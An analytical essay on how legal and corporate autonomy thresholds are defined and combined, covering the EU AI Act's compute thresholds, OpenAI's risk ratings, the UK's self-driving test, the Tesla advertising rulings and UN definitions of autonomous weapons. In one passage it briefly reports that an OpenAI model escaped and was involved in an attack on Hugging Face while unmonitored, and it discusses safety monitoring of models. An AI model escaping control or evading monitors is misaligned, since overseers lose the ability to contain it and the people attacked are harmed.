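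A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) and each token (a small piece of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while training one of the same size on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above it. The two models would probably behave much alike, and classifying them requires no test of autonomy or anything else.

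The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes computation as easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk. A threshold based on computation can miss small models with harmful capabilities and burden evaluators with many large models that have only benign ones. The Forum concludes that such thresholds are at best a first filter. The EU AI Act provides a remedy for each error. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no such risk.

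Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission's decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
- its reach among businesses, with a high impact on the market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
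- the number of registered end users

"Level of autonomy" is part of the item on benchmarks and evaluations, along with the model's adaptability and the tools it can use. The Commission has to consider the criteria, but a model doesn't have to meet any particular one, and the Annex gives no weights. The Commission could designate a chatbot with tens of millions of users and very little autonomy. It could also designate a highly autonomous model with few users, but it would need to explain why that model's capabilities were equivalent to those of the leading models.

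A developer can face both kinds of threshold at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not. A large model could therefore fall under the European rules without reaching High in any of OpenAI's categories.

### Why a precautionary trigger can use "or"

Safeguards are worth applying well before anyone is sure that a model needs them. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L if the model is dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, applying them makes sense when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, any probability above 2% is enough.

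If there is a 5% probability that a model has crossed the threshold, a company should apply the safeguards, but a journalist who reports that the model has crossed it will be wrong 19 times out of 20. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August and Park's article the next day were about the same evaluations, which were good enough evidence for OpenAI to apply safeguards but not for Park to report that the model had crossed the threshold.

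An "or" suits a precautionary threshold because each added route can only increase the number of models it catches. If OpenAI had required both routes before tightening security, the evidence it published on 1 September would not have triggered anything. A factual claim that combines several conditions needs "and" because it is false if any of them is missing. For example, the claim that a model can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself is false if the model can't plan them, can't execute them, or can't do both independently.

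When any one criterion can trigger a threshold, the resulting false alarms can be burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It already required this monitoring when models as capable as Sol used tools in training or evaluation, and after the August finding it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. False alarms can also pause research and block defensive work. Caution is a greater disadvantage when competitors don't share it. OpenAI complained in November that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that uncertainty gives any company a reason to wait for proof.

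The Hugging Face attack shows the harm that missing a threshold crossing can cause. Constantin reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Three and a half weeks of restrictions on a model that turned out to need them seem a small burden by comparison.

A "cannot rule out" finding depends on the tests as much as on the model, so an evaluator with poor tests can rule out very little. As models improve, the finding may become true of every new release, and staff may come to treat it as a formality. It is most useful when the evaluator sets a date for a firmer answer and names the evidence that would settle the question, as METR did when it limited its projection for OpenAI's models to six months.

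### Reading an "or" as an "and"

A model can cross a disjunctive threshold by meeting only one of its criteria, though it is easy to assume that the model meets them all. Astra's Critical classification, for example, doesn't show that it can carry out novel attacks from start to finish, because some Critical models may only be able to build exploits. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show that Astra can do this either. OpenAI says that Astra had no part in it, so it is evidence about a different model.

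Astra may still be able to carry out such attacks. Either route is enough to meet the threshold, so once an evaluator has established one, the threshold doesn't require them to finish testing the other. A designation based on the exploit route therefore gives no information about the attack route. Two models at the same level may also have quite different abilities, so a shared label is a poor basis for comparing them.

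OpenAI followed the word "Critical" with a sentence explaining what it meant in Astra's case. That sentence describes only the exploit route, so readers can tell what the rating was based on. The "systemic risk" label under the EU's AI Act is less clear, because it could reflect a detailed assessment of a model's capabilities, including its autonomy, or only the size of its training run.

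## Self-driving cars: the legal test and the marketing

A company that calls its model "Critical", or says that it is AGI, usually judges for itself whether the model fits the definition. Carmakers in Britain will soon be unable to do the same with the term "self-driving". The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lists the conditions a vehicle must meet and requires a government minister, the Secretary of State, to decide whether it meets them. Advertising a vehicle as self-driving without the minister's authorisation will be a crime.

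### The self-driving test

To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must have a feature that somebody designed or adapted to let it travel autonomously. The vehicle must also be able to use that feature to travel autonomously in a way that is both safe and legal. The Act defines each of these terms:

- A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".
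- It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard".
- It travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

A vehicle must meet all of these conditions to pass the test. The minister assesses it for particular locations and circumstances, so a car that passes on a dry motorway might fail in a snowy village. Every authorisation therefore has to specify where and when it applies.

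### A car that drives while somebody watches

Suppose a car steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself on a motorway while the driver watches the road, ready to grab the wheel. The car's equipment is in control, so the car meets the first part of the definition of travelling autonomously. It fails the second part because the driver is monitoring the road in order to intervene.

This is true however well the car drives. A driver who never touches the wheel in 1,000 miles has still been monitoring the car the whole way. The trip is also weak evidence that the car could drive safely alone. A car that needs a correction once every 2,000 miles on average has about a 61% chance of needing none in 1,000 miles. If it drove 12,000 miles a year with nobody watching, it would need about six corrections that nobody would make.

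If the driver falls asleep, nobody is monitoring the car, so it is travelling autonomously as the Act defines the word. It still fails the self-driving test, because nobody designed it to travel that way and it probably can't do so safely. "Autonomously" only describes who is controlling and watching the car at the time, so the test needs its other conditions to establish what the car can do.

The person watching doesn't have to be in the driver's seat. A photograph in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) shows a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of a Tesla Robotaxi in Austin, Texas. If the monitor was watching the road and ready to intervene, the taxi was not travelling autonomously under the British definition. The same would apply to someone watching by video from an office, but probably not to someone who only helps after a car has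 stopped and sent a request for advice.

### The SAE levels

Engineers usually describe driving automation with the levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. The levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, and they differ in how they divide duties between the driver and the car.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Acting when the system can't cope |
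|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

A Level 2 driver has to supervise constantly, while a Level 3 driver may look away but must be ready to take over on request. If something fails, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe condition, for example by stopping at the roadside, so the person inside can be asleep. Level 4 cars work only in certain areas or conditions, while Level 5 cars have no such limit.

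A Level 2 car can't travel autonomously under the Act while its driver supervises it, as Level 2 requires. Cars at Level 3 and above can, but their level doesn't establish that they pass the self-driving test. J3016 classifies a feature by what its maker designed it to do, so a car can be Level 4 and still be dangerous. The level therefore mostly concerns the Act's design condition, and the Act also requires the car to be capable of driving safely and legally.

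The Act also requires more than Level 3 does when a person has to take over. If a car can prompt its user to take control, the minister must set requirements that give the user enough time and keep the car driving safely in the meantime. As far as reasonably practicable, the car must also deal safely with a user who never responds. Under J3016, dealing with an unresponsive user is mainly a Level 4 duty.

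Some carmakers advertise "Level 2+" systems, although J3016 has no such level. The plus sign suggests that a car is partway to Level 3, but its driver still has to watch the road, however good the system is.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in California

Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its system would "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature", Wccftech reports. The DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, took action against Tesla because its advertising suggested otherwise. The DMV's *Accusation* (2022) is stamped July 2022, though the department's later press releases date its accusations to November 2023.

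According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to Tesla's description of a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It alleged that Tesla presented driver assistance as practically the same as autonomous driving, even though cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

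Tesla replied in 2023 that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had let the company use them, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers argued that Tesla had told drivers in numerous disclosures to supervise the car. They also said that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, Claims Journal reports.

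The argument about "capability" is weaker than the one about the disclosures. In the terms of the British test, it amounts to saying only that somebody designed the car intending it to drive itself one day, while the name seems to mean that it already can. A buyer who reads the disclosures learns that the car needs supervision. But many people see the name and never read the disclosures, which were needed partly because the name implied the opposite.

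After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla. According to the Daily Dot, the judge reasoned that consumers would probably believe a car with Full Self-Driving Capability "can travel safely without a human driver's constant, undivided attention", and that this belief was wrong. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that the judge found the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, while "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

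The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before a dealer suspension would begin. On 17 February 2026, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so it kept both licences.

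Tesla also sued to reverse the ruling, in a complaint dated 13 February. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear statements that the features did not make the car autonomous. No court appears to have overturned the ruling since, and Tesla has complied with it.

In a separate consumer case, a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims because there was no proof that every member had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court ruled on whether buyers could sue as a group, not on whether the statement was true. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

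### What drivers take the names to mean

The best-known study of these names is *What's in a name?* (2020), by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group. Teoh surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each person heard two of the names, without the brands or any description, and answered questions about what would be safe to do while using each system.

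Forty-eight per cent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system named Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for every other name. With about 800 answers per name, a gap of 15 points is far too large to be due to chance. More respondents also thought it would be safe to read, text or look at the scenery with Autopilot than with any other system. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap, against 3% for the other systems.

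Many participants had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so some of the difference may come from its reputation rather than the word itself. The survey also measured first impressions, which ownership might correct. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla commissioned a survey of 675 owners in Germany in 2016, after German regulators criticised the name. According to Auto Express, 98% of respondents understood that the driver is expected to stay in control at all times.

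These results can both be true, because Tesla asked owners what the driver is expected to do, while Teoh asked the public what would be safe. A person can know a rule and still think it safe to break. Tesla's survey didn't compare names, so it can't show whether owners would have understood the system better under a plainer name. Electrek, a persistent critic of the company, reports that a poll Tesla presented in the California case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names.

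Experience with a system doesn't reliably remove the confusion. In 2022, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the same institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Of these, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPilot Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Super Cruise had the highest share despite its vaguer name, perhaps because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. A system's name affects what people expect from a car they haven't used, but the way the system behaves may have more influence on what its owners expect.

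### Britain's marketing offences

As well as worrying about individual crashes, Britain's Department for Transport argues that overselling driver assistance undermines trust in both assistance and true self-driving, according to Pinsent Masons. In *Automated vehicles* (2025), the department consulted on which words to protect and found strong support for reserving certain terms.

The UK Parliament has created two marketing offences, one of which covers specific words. *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) explains that from 7 January 2027, a business may not use eight terms to promote an unauthorised vehicle to drivers in Great Britain. Six are restricted outright: "automated driving", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The other two, "automated" and "autonomous", are restricted only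 when they describe the whole vehicle. An advert can still mention "autonomous emergency braking" because the phrase describes a single function.

The broader offence covers any communication likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would probably fall under the narrower offence because it contains a restricted term, and adding "supervised" does not seem to provide a defence. "Autopilot" and "Robotaxi" are not on the list of restricted terms, so a prosecutor would have to show that they were likely to confuse drivers.

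Either offence can lead to an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison or both. Company directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect. Exaggerated claims may separately break consumer law, under which the Competition and Markets Authority can impose a penalty of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover without first going to court.

The word restrictions are law but not yet in force. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that Parliament's period for objecting ended on 17 October 2026. Morgan Lewis expects the broader offence to take effect in January, on the same day as the word restrictions.

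The part of the Act that contains the self-driving test and the authorisation scheme was not yet in force in June 2026. Companies can also use the protected terms for vehicles that the government has listed as self-driving under a 2018 law, until the new scheme replaces it. Rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. A permit is not an authorisation, and the trade body techUK has asked the government to clarify when a company can start using the protected terms for a vehicle that it previously only trialled.

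### Who decides, and what happens if they change their mind

Under the British scheme, a carmaker can't authorise its own car. The minister has to decide whether the car meets the test, and the authorisation takes effect only when it appears in a public register. By contrast, OpenAI wrote the conditions for "Critical" and decided that Astra met them, and Nvidia's chief executive didn't need anyone's agreement to announce that AGI had arrived.

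The minister can also take an authorisation away. A vehicle must meet every condition to gain one, so it makes sense that failing any single condition puts it at risk. The minister may act if the vehicle no longer passes the test everywhere it is authorised, breaches another requirement or commits a traffic infraction. The minister can also suspend an authorisation temporarily during an inquiry, on suspicion alone. A suspended vehicle counts as unauthorised for the marketing offences, so its maker has to stop advertising it as self-driving.

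These penalties make sense for carmakers because they gain from overstating how autonomous their cars are. An AI company whose model is close to a dangerous autonomy threshold may instead gain from understating the model's abilities, since admitting that it has crossed the threshold can delay its release. A law for those thresholds would also need to penalize understatement.

### How safe is "acceptably safe"?

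"Safely" is the vaguest condition in the test. The Act leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve before the minister can authorise any vehicle. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall. This standard is more definite than "acceptably safe", but nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, and official statistics also include drivers who were drunk, tired or on the phone.

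Even with an agreed rate, testing would be slow. If people cause r deaths per mile, a car has to drive about 3/r miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that this would take 275 million miles at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the distance needed to match their rate doubles to 550 million miles. Regulators can learn faster from minor crashes and simulations, but then they have to judge how well those predict deaths.

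An overall crash rate can also work as a compensatory score. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers overall, but twice as often with cyclists, might be "acceptably safe" on average but still unacceptable to cyclists. The Act's wording doesn't settle whether a vehicle has to be as safe as human drivers for each group of road users.

"Legally" has a similar problem. Suppose the minister accepts a risk of one infraction per 100,000 miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year would commit about 300 infractions annually, and each would be a ground for varying, suspending or withdrawing the authorisation. The minister doesn't have to act on any of them, so the standard will depend heavily on the minister's discretion.

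For the confusion offence, the law assumes that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself safely and legally, even if it can. A company whose driverless car lacks only authorisation could therefore commit the offence by describing the car accurately in its marketing.

Both offences concern vehicles that lack authorisation, so neither seems to cover a company that exaggerates what an authorised car can do. If the minister authorises a car to drive itself only on motorways in good weather, its maker could still advertise it as "self-driving". A buyer who thought the car could also drive itself home from the motorway would have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

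## Autonomous weapons: definitions that exclude too much

Unlike carmakers, governments negotiating limits on autonomous weapons have reason to understate autonomy, since a weapon that falls outside the definition stays unrestricted. They can exclude more weapons by adding conditions to the definition. Each condition may sound like a fair description of a frightening weapon, but with enough conditions, no weapon meets them all.

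Once activated, an autonomous weapon chooses a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) does the detailed work and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

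### China's five characteristics

China submitted a position paper to the experts' meeting in April 2018, which 84 countries attended, according to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists the five characteristics by which China described these weapons:

- Lethality: the weapon can kill.
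- Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all five conditions. It might kill its own side's soldiers, its commanders couldn't stop it for a ceasefire, and after a while it might do things nobody had planned. China's army seems especially unlikely to build one. Kania describes a command culture so centralised that its leaders hesitate to give even human officers much autonomy.

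A ban on such weapons would therefore have restricted China very little. Days after submitting the paper, China's delegation called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition to test fully autonomous drone swarms.

Because each characteristic is necessary, a state can escape the ban by changing whichever one is easiest. Adding an off switch would be enough, even if nobody was watching closely enough to use it. Kania notes that limited human involvement, or an ability to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets, would also take a weapon outside the definition. She thinks a ban on these terms could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise the weapons it leaves out. The 2011 edition of the Chinese military's own dictionary gave a much broader definition of an artificially intelligent weapon, as one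 that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The weapon did not have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

### "Include but not limited to"

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) keeps the five characteristics but now uses them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would prohibit. "Acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous, but they comply with the laws of war, and people always control them and can suspend them at any time. China would regulate these, though each country would choose its own measures. This improves on the 2018 version because it no longer excludes a weapon from discussion for lacking one of the five characteristics.

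China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. If a weapon needs all the characteristics to be unacceptable, adding a sixth makes the category smaller. The phrase could also mean that other characteristics might make a weapon unacceptable by themselves, which would make the category larger. Such a phrase usually widens a definition. The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon, for instance, "includes, but is not limited to" weapons that a supervisor can override, so it may cover other kinds too.

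The paper's next paragraph supports the stricter reading, at least for the ban. China suggests a treaty to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics", which it considers "clearly" anti-human. The word "clearly" allows for less obvious cases, but China doesn't propose banning those. Some weapons also fit neither of China's two categories. For example, a lethal weapon that nobody controls or can stop, but that attacks only tanks, doesn't have all five characteristics and doesn't count as acceptable either.

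China wants to keep the prohibition narrow partly because much of the technology also has civilian uses, so a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. It also argues that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, because it plays no part in killing. Even within the "killing chain", which runs from observation to action, China says autonomy at one link doesn't necessarily make attacks indiscriminate. It concludes that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

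These are reasonable arguments for a narrow ban. A limited rule that the major militaries accept could do more good than a broad one they reject, and China's model, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, is also narrow. But that protocol bans a weapon that an army could find useful, and China's arguments don't justify a ban on weapons that nobody wants.

In 2017, Britain's Ministry of Defence also set a very high threshold, defining autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the ministry chose this definition so that it could reject autonomous weapons publicly. They argue against designing a definition so that nothing yet meets it, a complaint similar to the one about moving goalposts in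 disputes over general intelligence. The ministry has since softened its definition.

### Select and engage

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition still requires several conditions at once, but the directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Because the definition covers what a weapon "can" do, a weapon with an automatic mode qualifies even if its crew usually approves every shot.

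The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on the same two "critical functions", selecting and engaging targets. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with two other campaign groups, adds that the weapon does this by processing sensor data rather than through human input. The American military and its critics therefore largely agree on what an autonomous weapon is, but disagree about what to do about it.

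Lundgren and Wood call this the "standard" view and object that it covers too much. It includes missile interceptors, landmines and missiles that home in on radar, some of which have existed for decades. Taken literally, it even includes dogs trained for combat. A ban on everything it covers would abolish most missile defence.

However, a treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly without banning them all. The ICRC wants to prohibit those that either are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Because these conditions are in the prohibitions, a weapon that fails one is exempt only from that prohibition, whereas failing a condition in the definition would exempt it from every rule in the treaty.

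### What "identify" adds

For two years, the UN experts argued about whether to add a third function, "identify", to the definition. The July 2024 draft, which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces, described a weapon that can "select and engage" a target. The draft discussed in September 2025 used the same two verbs, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists "identify" among the most disputed issues of that session. By December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target", and the June 2026 draft kept all three verbs.

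Each of these drafts joins its conditions with "and", so adding "identify" can only shrink the set of weapons that count as autonomous. With "or" or "and/or", adding it could only enlarge the set. Software that identifies possible targets for an officer to approve would then count as autonomous, and so might a missile that flies by itself to a building somebody has chosen. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that choosing the target is what separates an autonomous weapon from both of these. Joining "select" and "engage" with "and" therefore seems right.

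The purpose of "identify" is less clear. A landmine reacts to weight on its pressure plate, so arguably it never identifies anything. Requiring identification may therefore exclude the crudest weapons, which are the least able to tell a soldier from a farmer. It also gives states a possible excuse. If a commander loads a description of an enemy tank before launch, a government might claim that a person did the identifying, even though the weapon found the tanks and selected which to hit.

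When the chair's team restored "identify", it also added a new subparagraph, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In September 2026, the chair told delegates that a weapon given a category of targets is not excluded from the definition if the weapon itself determines which objects in that category to attack (UN transcript). Nigeria supported his proposal to add "specific" to a phrase about groups of targets (UN transcript). The addition would presumably make it harder to present a whole category as a target that somebody had already chosen.

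### Iron Dome under each definition

Israel's Iron Dome uses radar to track incoming rockets, predicts where they will land and fires interceptors at those that threaten populated areas. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* classes it as a defensive autonomous weapon, because attacks come so fast that the response has to be automatic. Suppose a crew has set it to fire without waiting for approval but can still stop it. The table compares Iron Dome in this setting with an ordinary landmine that explodes when someone steps on it.

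| Definition | Iron Dome, firing automatically | Landmine |
|---|---|---|
| China's five characteristics | No: the crew can stop it, and it attacks only certain targets | No: it doesn't learn |
| Britain, 2017 | No: it doesn't understand intent | No: it doesn't understand intent |
| US directive | Yes | Yes |
| UN experts' text, 2026 | Probably | Doubtful: it may not "identify" |
| The same three verbs joined by "or" | Yes, even if the crew approves each launch | Yes |

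The UN entry for Iron Dome is only "probably" because the experts' final text requires a weapon to be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A rocket has no crew, so destroying it doesn't directly kill anyone. Lundgren and Wood argue that falling debris can kill people below, which makes many weapons designed to hit objects "capable of" causing loss of life. A government that wanted to exempt its interceptors could answer that the text refers to deaths from the attack itself, not from debris.

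Covering Iron Dome would not mean banning it. Under the ICRC's approach, a predictable system that attacks rockets would face restrictions at most.

The landmine is the more troubling case. It kills without human control, nobody can call it off from a distance, and it doesn't distinguish between a soldier and a child. It has four of China's five characteristics and falls outside the definition only because it doesn't learn. The CCW has separate rules for mines, but there might be none for a new kind of weapon with the same four characteristics.

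### What removing a condition changes

A useful way to test a condition is to compare the harm that two weapons would do if they differed only in whether they met it. If the harm is about the same, the condition only reduces the number of weapons the definition covers, and removing it would add weapons that are no milder.

The requirement that a weapon evolve, or learn, is the hardest to justify. A weapon that kills indiscriminately and can't be stopped is a disaster whether or not it learns. Learning does matter, mainly because it makes a weapon harder to predict, and *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) includes the ability to adapt among four key aspects of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is a reason to restrict weapons that learn, but it doesn't justify exempting all other weapons from the definition.

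Lundgren and Wood add that a weapon that learns in the field almost certainly couldn't pass the testing that militaries must do before using it. They object to including learning in the definition because it would portray all autonomous weapons as uncontrollable and so prejudge the debate against them. But a ban that applies only to weapons with every listed characteristic, including learning, would exempt nearly all autonomous weapons.

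The other four characteristics are harder to judge:

- An off switch could prevent many deaths if a weapon hunts for hours, but few if it strikes within seconds of activation.
- Indiscriminate killing makes a weapon far worse, but the laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. A ban limited to indiscriminate weapons would mostly forbid what is already illegal.
- Lethality seems an obvious requirement, and China argues that looking beyond it would be contrary to the CCW's goal. Yet the blinding-laser protocol that China wants to imitate covers weapons designed to injure people permanently, not to kill them.
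- Autonomy is essential, but China requires it throughout "the entire process". If a person plans a drone's route and the drone decides whom to kill, the victims are no better off because someone chose the route.

China could solve much of the problem by keeping its list and changing how the items combine. Among weapons that are lethal and operate without human control, the other three characteristics can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A ban that requires all three covers one of these combinations, while a ban that requires at least one covers seven. The second ban leaves out only weapons that people can stop, that distinguish between targets and that don't evolve beyond expectations, which are close to what China itself calls acceptable. It would still have to require both lethality and autonomy, because otherwise it would cover every rifle.

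### Where the talks stand

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the talks, as saying that 128 states had agreed. China belongs to the treaty and did not block the report. The report's basic definition doesn't require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

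That is a real change from 2018, but the report is not a treaty and leaves open whether any future instrument will be legally binding. In October 2025, the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported negotiating a binding agreement only "when the conditions are mature". States may also find it easier to accept a broad definition when it imposes no obligations. The United States has a broad definition in its own directive, but ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient.

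The CCW's members began their five-yearly review conference on 16 November. Human Rights Watch and its partners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia raised procedural objections, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words.

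They finished after four in the morning on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

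Two more years of talks also give states time to add conditions to the definition. In August, the ICRC (2026) called the experts' draft definition "workable and principled" and warned against reducing its scope. Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW, where they would not need all 128 members to agree. That could protect a broad definition from states that want to narrow it. But those states could then refuse to sign, and a treaty without the main arms producers might not restrict many more weapons than a ban on those with all five of China's characteristics.
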